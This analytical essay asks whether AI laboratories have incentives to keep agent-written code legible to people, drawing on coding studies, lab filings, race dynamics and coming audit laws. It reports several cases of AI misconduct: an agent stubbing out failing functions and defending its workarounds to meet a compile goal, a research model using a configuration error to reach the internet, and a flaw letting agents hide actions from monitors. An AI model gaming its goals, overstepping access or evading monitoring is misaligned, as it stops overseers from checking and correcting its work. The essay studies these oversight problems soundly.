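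The experiment found no sign that AI assistance made the code harder to maintain, but it could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase. About half of all participants took breaks, so the study often relied on their own estimates of their working time. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents, and a single task can't show what happens after dozens of changes. Four people using AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody working without it added more than 660. Much of the extra material in the largest solution was comments, tests and a ready-made library, but someone may still have to maintain it.

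*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked open-source projects for several months, comparing 806 that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The projects using Cursor added several times as much code as expected in the first month, but this advantage disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

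Much of the extra complexity came from the larger amount of code, but after accounting for size, the projects were still about 9% more complex than comparable ones. The study's published coefficient implies that a 42% rise in complexity reduces the code a project adds the following month by about 22%, although the paper's text suggests a stronger effect. Complexity would still have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the entire speed gain. The researchers suspect that many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

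A Cursor settings file shows only that someone in a project tried the tool. The projects adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, so the results may not apply to current agents. The two studies are compatible, since a developer may have no trouble extending one AI-assisted feature, while a project that accumulates such features month after month becomes harder to change.

### What the author gains

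In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company in the 2026 study set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that such a target will draw effort away from anything it doesn't count, including legibility.

The evidence for this is mixed. He et al. found that pull requests for updates, tests, documentation and clean-up grew as fast as the rest, so developers didn't abandon maintenance. The company also didn't reverse a larger share of its changes. But the researchers sorted the pull requests partly by their titles, which AI tools often write, and they warn that counting reversed changes doesn't measure maintainability. Output rose mainly as each developer gained experience with AI, not because of the target, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46.

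Training can push an AI agent towards quick results, much as salary and promotion can push a human developer. In one common method, reinforcement learning, a model attempts many programming tasks, a program tests each solution, and training makes the kinds of attempts that passed more likely. If the task ends when the tests have run, the model never has to change the same code six months later, just as an author who hands over a module on the day of release never has to maintain it. Training therefore doesn't penalise code that passes the tests but is confusing.

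Suppose a quick patch passes the tests 92% of the time and a clean restructuring passes 90% of the time. Training that rewards only passing tests will favour the patch, even if the restructuring would save the organization 36 days. Such training rewards clean code only when it helps the model finish the current task.

Longer training tasks could change this, just as judging managers on several years of results could. Suppose each task consists of five successive changes to the same program. If patches pass 92% of the time on the first change, and five percentage points less often on each later one, they average 82%. If clean code passes 90% of the time throughout, training will favour clean code.

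*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents on repeated changes of this kind and measures two ways their code decays. Structural erosion means that more and more of a program's branching logic ends up in functions that are already complicated, because the agent patches an existing function for each new requirement. In one code-search program, most of the branching logic ended up in a single function even though the agent had added others around it. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match patterns for redundant code. A 1,000-line program with 150 redundant lines and 100 duplicates, including 50 lines that are both, has a verbosity of 20%.

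In the comparison described at the start, agents did worse when they built on agent-written code. This result and the ones above are consistent with short-sighted training, but they don't prove that it is the cause, because models also learn from human code, much of it messy, and companies rarely publish full details of the rewards they use.

The Bun port gives a clearer example of an agent meeting the immediate goal in a way that makes later work harder. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending other workarounds. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

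An organization can correct an AI agent with a single instruction, which is much easier than changing a promotion system. But someone has to give that instruction, and a developer under pressure to double the number of changes they complete has little reason to give it.

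## Would a positive payoff move laboratories that automate research?

AI laboratories, which develop the most advanced models, could get clear code more easily than most organizations because they train their agents as well as instruct them. They also use these agents to build the next models. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports the company's claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. The company also says that from July to September, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The prospectus does not define a contribution, and nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

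People outside the company have an interest in this code too. Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, process training data and automate safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If people can't follow a safety test's code, they can't easily tell whether the test measures what it should, or whether an agent has changed it so that a model would pass. People's ability to check and correct what AI systems have done therefore depends partly on legible code.

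A hopeful argument is that laboratories will keep their code legible out of self-interest. It needs five premises:

1. Legibility saves a laboratory more than it costs over a system's life.
2. The people who make the decisions can see this.
3. Those people receive enough of the benefit.
4. They plan far enough ahead for the savings to count.
5. The legibility that pays is legibility to people, at the level that oversight needs.

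If any of these is false, the payoff alone won't be enough, although a laboratory might still do the work because of a law or its own principles.

### One day a week on clean-up

The OpenAI team that built a million-line product with Codex had to work to keep the code orderly almost from the start. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including poor ones. Lopopolo reports that the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but could not keep pace with the new code. The engineers then wrote their rules into the repository, such as using shared tools instead of writing a new version each time. Codex now searches regularly for code that breaks the rules, updates a quality grade for each part of the product and proposes small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

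The team also spent time on written explanations. It first tried one large instruction file, but the file soon went out of date and Codex could not distinguish current rules from obsolete ones. The team replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that links to design notes, plans, decision records and a list of known debt. Automatic checks confirm that the notes are current and linked to each other. Other checks reject code that breaks the product's fixed structure and give Codex repair instructions in the error message. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team using agents needs it early.

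Cleaning up every Friday took a fifth of the team's working week. To produce as much overall, the team had to get at least 25% more done on each of the other four days than it would have without the clean-up. Lopopolo doesn't report such a comparison, but he estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. He argues that fixing technical debt continuously is almost always better than letting it build up. He also says that nobody yet knows how well such a system will stay coherent over years.

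This is one team's judgement after five months, and OpenAI, which sells Codex, has an interest in the result, as Thoughtworks engineer Birgitta Böckeler notes in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026). She observes that all the measures in the account serve maintainability, and that it gives too little detail on how the team checked that the product did what it should. She also doubts that adding such a system to an older, less orderly codebase would always be worth the effort. A laboratory with years of accumulated research code might therefore find the work less worthwhile than a team that started with an empty repository.

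Anthropic's accounts give another reason to think that legibility pays. According to Business Standard's report on an amended filing, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. Agents' time is therefore no longer a minor expense. If clean code reduced all this use by at least 7%, as in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, the saving would be worth at least 7% of those staff costs. This is a high estimate, because much of the use isn't coding, some of the code is presumably clean already, and Claude may cost Anthropic less to run than customers pay for it.

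### What a leak revealed

In a small team, the people who decide to clean up the code also see the results. OpenAI's engineers directed the agents themselves and noticed within days when the code deteriorated. In a larger company, the executives who set priorities may never look at the code.

In March 2026, outsiders got a rare view of one laboratory's code when Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, in roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data.

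One critic read the code as evidence of neglect. techtrenches.dev's *The Snake That Ate Itself* describes a 3,167-line function with 486 branch points, which did so many jobs that one commenter thought it should be eight to ten modules. The post also quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's lead engineer, as saying in December 2025 that the tool had written all his contributions to it in the previous 30 days.

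This is an unconfirmed, hostile reading of one product, and some of the post's line counts are hard to reconcile. The critic also infers that Anthropic's model-training code must be just as bad, but the leak included none of it. Even if the description is accurate, it doesn't prove that Anthropic made a mistake, since the company may have decided that a later model would untangle the function with less effort. Uncertainty about whether the product would survive is a weaker excuse, because Claude Code was already one of Anthropic's most popular products.

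According to a comment in the leaked code, repeated failures of one feature were wasting about 250,000 calls to Anthropic's models every day. The critic concludes that someone knew about the fault and released the software anyway, though programmers also write such comments to explain a repair, in which case this one would be a good design note. Either way, Anthropic had counted the wasted calls. Software can automatically record an agent's failed calls, tokens and repeated edits, but not the time an engineer loses to a confusing function. Managers at a laboratory may therefore see waste much more clearly when code confuses agents than when it confuses people.

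As quoted on techtrenches.dev, Cherny responded to the leak by looking for ways to go faster instead of adding process, using more automation and having Claude check the results. This might well prevent another packaging error, but it wouldn't help any person understand the code better.

### Who at the laboratory would benefit

Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae. At least 82% of the staff had joined in the previous 21 months. Rapid growth makes legible code more valuable, because thousands of newcomers have to learn systems that other people or agents built.

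It doesn't make legibility more valuable to the people who write the code. The growth figures don't show how long people stay, although People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic lists losing key staff among its risks. Suppose an engineer stays with the company for years but moves to a new project every six months on average. By the earlier formula for short stays, the engineer would recover only five of the ten days spent in the shared example, even if they did all the module's upkeep. If agents cut those ten days to two, the engineer would gain three days. But agents now do much of the upkeep too, so much of the saving would be a lower computing bill, which doesn't benefit the engineer personally.

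Published figures add to the pressure. Anthropic cited code output per engineer to investors as evidence of productivity, but it has no comparable figure for how well anyone understands that code. If managers also judge engineers by code output, that measure has the same weakness as the pull-request target described earlier.

The founders are better placed to be patient. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the seven jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so impatient shareholders can't easily overrule them. In Stein's model, however, managers favour current results more when they sell a larger fraction of their shares at today's price. Each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, and the founders can sell or give away up to 98% of their stock before they lose their vote. Their control lets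 them wait for later savings, but they may still have reason to want a high share price now.

### How a fast rival shortens the horizon

Competition can make even a patient owner act impatiently. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have Claude help build its successors and a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company that believes this will value a day saved before a rival overtakes it more than a day saved afterwards.

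Suppose a laboratory is ahead, and a rival has the same chance, h, of overtaking it in any month. Until then a saved day is worth a full day, and afterwards it is worth only a fraction, w. Over n months, an investment that saves s days a month is worth:

S = w × n × s + (1−w) × s × (1−h) × [1 − (1−h)^n] / h

The second part is the formula for an author who might leave, multiplied by the share of value that the laboratory loses when a rival overtakes it. For the 36 days saved in the shared example, it gives these results:

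| Median time before a rival overtakes | Discount rate per year if savings then become worthless | Value if savings become worthless | Value if savings keep half their worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 14.7 days | 25.4 days |
| 6 months | 300% | 8.0 days | 22.0 days |
| 7 weeks | about 17,000% | 1.9 days | 18.9 days |

Later savings are worth less when a rival is faster. If the median lead is seven weeks and savings become worthless once the lead is lost, the laboratory would refuse the ten days of work and would narrowly refuse even a two-day version. But that assumption about savings is extreme, because a laboratory that falls behind still has customers and can regain the lead, and a clear codebase might help. If savings after the lead is lost keep at least 24% of their value, the ten days are worthwhile even with a seven-week lead.

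Work that saves more time than it takes within about eight weeks is worthwhile, however little the later savings are worth. This may explain why a team under pressure to release a product would still give up its Fridays to such work. Laboratories racing each other have good reason to avoid any mess that would slow them down within weeks, but less reason to write notes for someone who will need them next year.

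Delay can also cost a laboratory far more in idle computing than in wages. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. The payments due by then average about $290 million a day, although they won't be even and much of the capacity serves customers. Leaving 0.1% of this capacity idle for one day because of extra work on a module would cost about $290,000, while ten days' pay for an engineer who earns $250,000 a year is about $10,000. A laboratory can avoid most of this cost by cleaning up code in the background, as the Codex team does, but it has a strong reason to refuse any review that holds up a training run.

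Research also produces short-lived code. A script for one experiment may run for only a few weeks, too short a time to justify ten days of extra work. But many experiments share systems for training models, processing data and testing behaviour. These systems are likely to last longer, and a mistake in one can affect every result that depends on it, so legibility is more valuable there for both the laboratory and its overseers.

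The race would discourage legibility less if all the laboratories had to do the same work. A laboratory that spends ten days on notes falls behind only if its rivals don't do the same. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (independent experts who work inside the company) but won't slow its development alone. Each laboratory can believe that more careful work is worthwhile for the industry and still decline to go first.

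### Incidents that cost weeks of training

In 2026, some failures of understanding had serious consequences much sooner than an ordinary maintenance problem would. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

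If legible code makes such a pause less likely, the laboratory gains more than the time saved on upkeep. The extra benefit is the reduction in the chance of a pause multiplied by the working time a pause would take away. Suppose a pause stops 2,000 people from working for five days, losing 10,000 person-days. The ten days spent in the shared example would then be recovered, on average, if they lowered the chance of a pause by just 0.1 percentage points. This benefit would matter even to a manager who discounted the future heavily, because the pause might otherwise happen next month.

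It is unknown whether clear code would have prevented the September incident. A reviewer might have noticed the configuration error more easily in a well-explained system, but none of these reports lists confusing code as a cause. OpenAI responded mainly with stronger security, monitoring and tests of how its models behave. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A laboratory that learns from such events may reasonably spend its next ten days improving its monitoring rather than the names in its code.

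When a laboratory prevents an incident, its competitors benefit too, but its accounts include only its own savings. According to People Matters, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would harm Anthropic's business.

The new safety paperwork might give laboratories a more regular reason to write clear code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. If people have to explain the same training system before every run, a clear system saves time each time. Suppose it saves three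 days per safety review. Four reviews would then make up for the ten days of work, however long the module lasted.

OpenAI also tests, during training and before release, whether it can monitor its models' reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. Readable reasoning helps a monitor, which may itself be an AI system, judge what an agent is doing on one task. It doesn't help an engineer who opens the finished code a year later, unless someone has saved the relevant explanation with it. So a laboratory could keep its models' reasoning readable while its code became harder for people to follow.

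### Readable to whom?

The weakest premise is that the payoff comes from legibility to people. The OpenAI team's standard was that code should be correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". Lopopolo writes that people may review changes but don't have to, and that agents now do almost all the reviewing. He considers human time and attention the team's only truly scarce resource, so it makes sense for the team to design code that needs as little of them as possible.

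Reading everything would have taken most of the engineers' time. About a million lines in roughly 1,500 changes is some 670 lines per change, and each engineer averaged 3.5 changes a day, or more than 2,300 lines. Someone who could carefully read 300 lines an hour would need nearly eight hours a day, not counting lines that Codex later replaced.

Some of the work done for Codex also helps people. An agent can't read decisions that exist only in engineers' memories or chats, so the team moved them into the repository, where a newcomer can find them too. Lopopolo compares the agent to an employee who joins three months later. But the standard doesn't require any person to understand the code, and people might not notice if what is legible to agents began to differ from what is legible to humans.

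A laboratory can therefore spend a good deal on legibility and still stop before people outside it could check its work. Suppose the ten days in the shared example consist of three kinds of work. The table uses new, invented figures and gives every cost and benefit as its value in days' wages:

| Extra work | Cost | Benefit to agents' work | Benefit to the laboratory's engineers | Losses that outsiders avoid | Laboratory's gain | Everyone's gain |
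|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent structure and automatic checks | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Clear names and design notes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Explanations and records that an outside reviewer can follow | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | −3 | 5 |

All ten days of work on legibility bring the laboratory a net gain of four days, but the first five alone bring a gain of seven. The laboratory would therefore leave out the explanations for outside reviewers, which come in the last five days, even if its managers knew all the figures, owned the company and never discounted the future. The average return on legibility can be positive even when the last part, which is the most useful for oversight, loses time.

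The laboratory's accounts already include the benefit to agents' work, since it lowers the computing bill. They include the benefit to engineers less reliably, because it appears only as part of the payroll. They include losses to outsiders only if those losses lead to lost sales, legal costs or regulation for the company.

Anthropic's prospectus illustrates this because its purpose is to warn investors about their own losses. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the company's warning that using AI in its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a related warning that the company might discover a capability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". That expense gives the company a financial reason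 to find problems early, but it has less financial reason to look for problems that would harm people without costing the company much.

### Making the laboratory count other people's losses

Legal liability would make a laboratory pay for some of the harm it causes. In the table, the explanations for outside reviewers take five days and save the laboratory two, so they become worthwhile once it expects to pay more than 37.5% of the outsiders' losses. A court could make it pay all the losses from an accident it can afford, but a catastrophe might cost far more than the company is worth. Vesti.bg's *Спешен въпрос за 2 трилиона долара и края на света* reports Anthropic's warning that even the global insurance industry may be unable to cover one. If the damage were ten times what the laboratory and its insurers could pay, they would bear only a tenth of it, which is too little to change the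 decision.

Audits could make the laboratory act before any harm occurs. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* reports that large developers of advanced AI must assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and protect employees who raise safety concerns. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in *United States* that the annual audits begin in 2028. New York's AI law takes effect in January 2027, and California's has applied since January 2026.

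Federal law imposes no comparable duty. Tam notes that several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none has become law. Six AI and technology companies have joined a White House accord that calls for external audits, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. The governor of Illinois has since asked the incoming Congress for federal rules on risk assessment, testing and monitoring.

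Whether an audit leads to more legible code depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only that a laboratory followed its own procedures might be satisfied with a complete set of forms, and the laboratory would then concentrate on the forms. A stricter auditor could choose recent experiments at random and ask an engineer who hadn't worked on them to explain what the agents did and repeat the result. A laboratory could pass that test reliably only by keeping records that people can follow. The deadline for reporting incidents may also help a little, because a company with three days to report one has less time to reconstruct what its agents did.

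The strongest incentive would be to require an outside reviewer's approval before a laboratory releases a model or starts the next stage of its training. Suppose missing explanations raise the chance of a delay by one percentage point. The laboratory would do the extra five days' work if the delay cost more than 300 days' wages. For an engineer paid $1,000 a day, that is $300,000, about the cost of leaving 0.1% of Anthropic's committed computing idle for a day. The high cost of delay gives laboratories a reason to avoid slow reviews, and if they couldn't skip the review, they would have a reason to make it quick.

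OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. But a company can relax its own rules when a rival gets ahead. A legal condition would also apply to competitors in the same jurisdiction, so complying would put the company at less of a disadvantage. Outside reviewers would also need enough time and access to read the code. If their time cost the laboratory nothing and releases didn't wait for them, they would be in the same position as the later maintainer in the shared example.

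Illinois's audits are still more than a year away, and agents now write code so quickly that much of what the first auditors examine may not exist yet. A laboratory that already knew the auditors' standard could tell its agents to keep suitable records as they write the code. If it learned the standard only in 2028, it would have to reconstruct the reasons for code that agents had written and perhaps no person had read.
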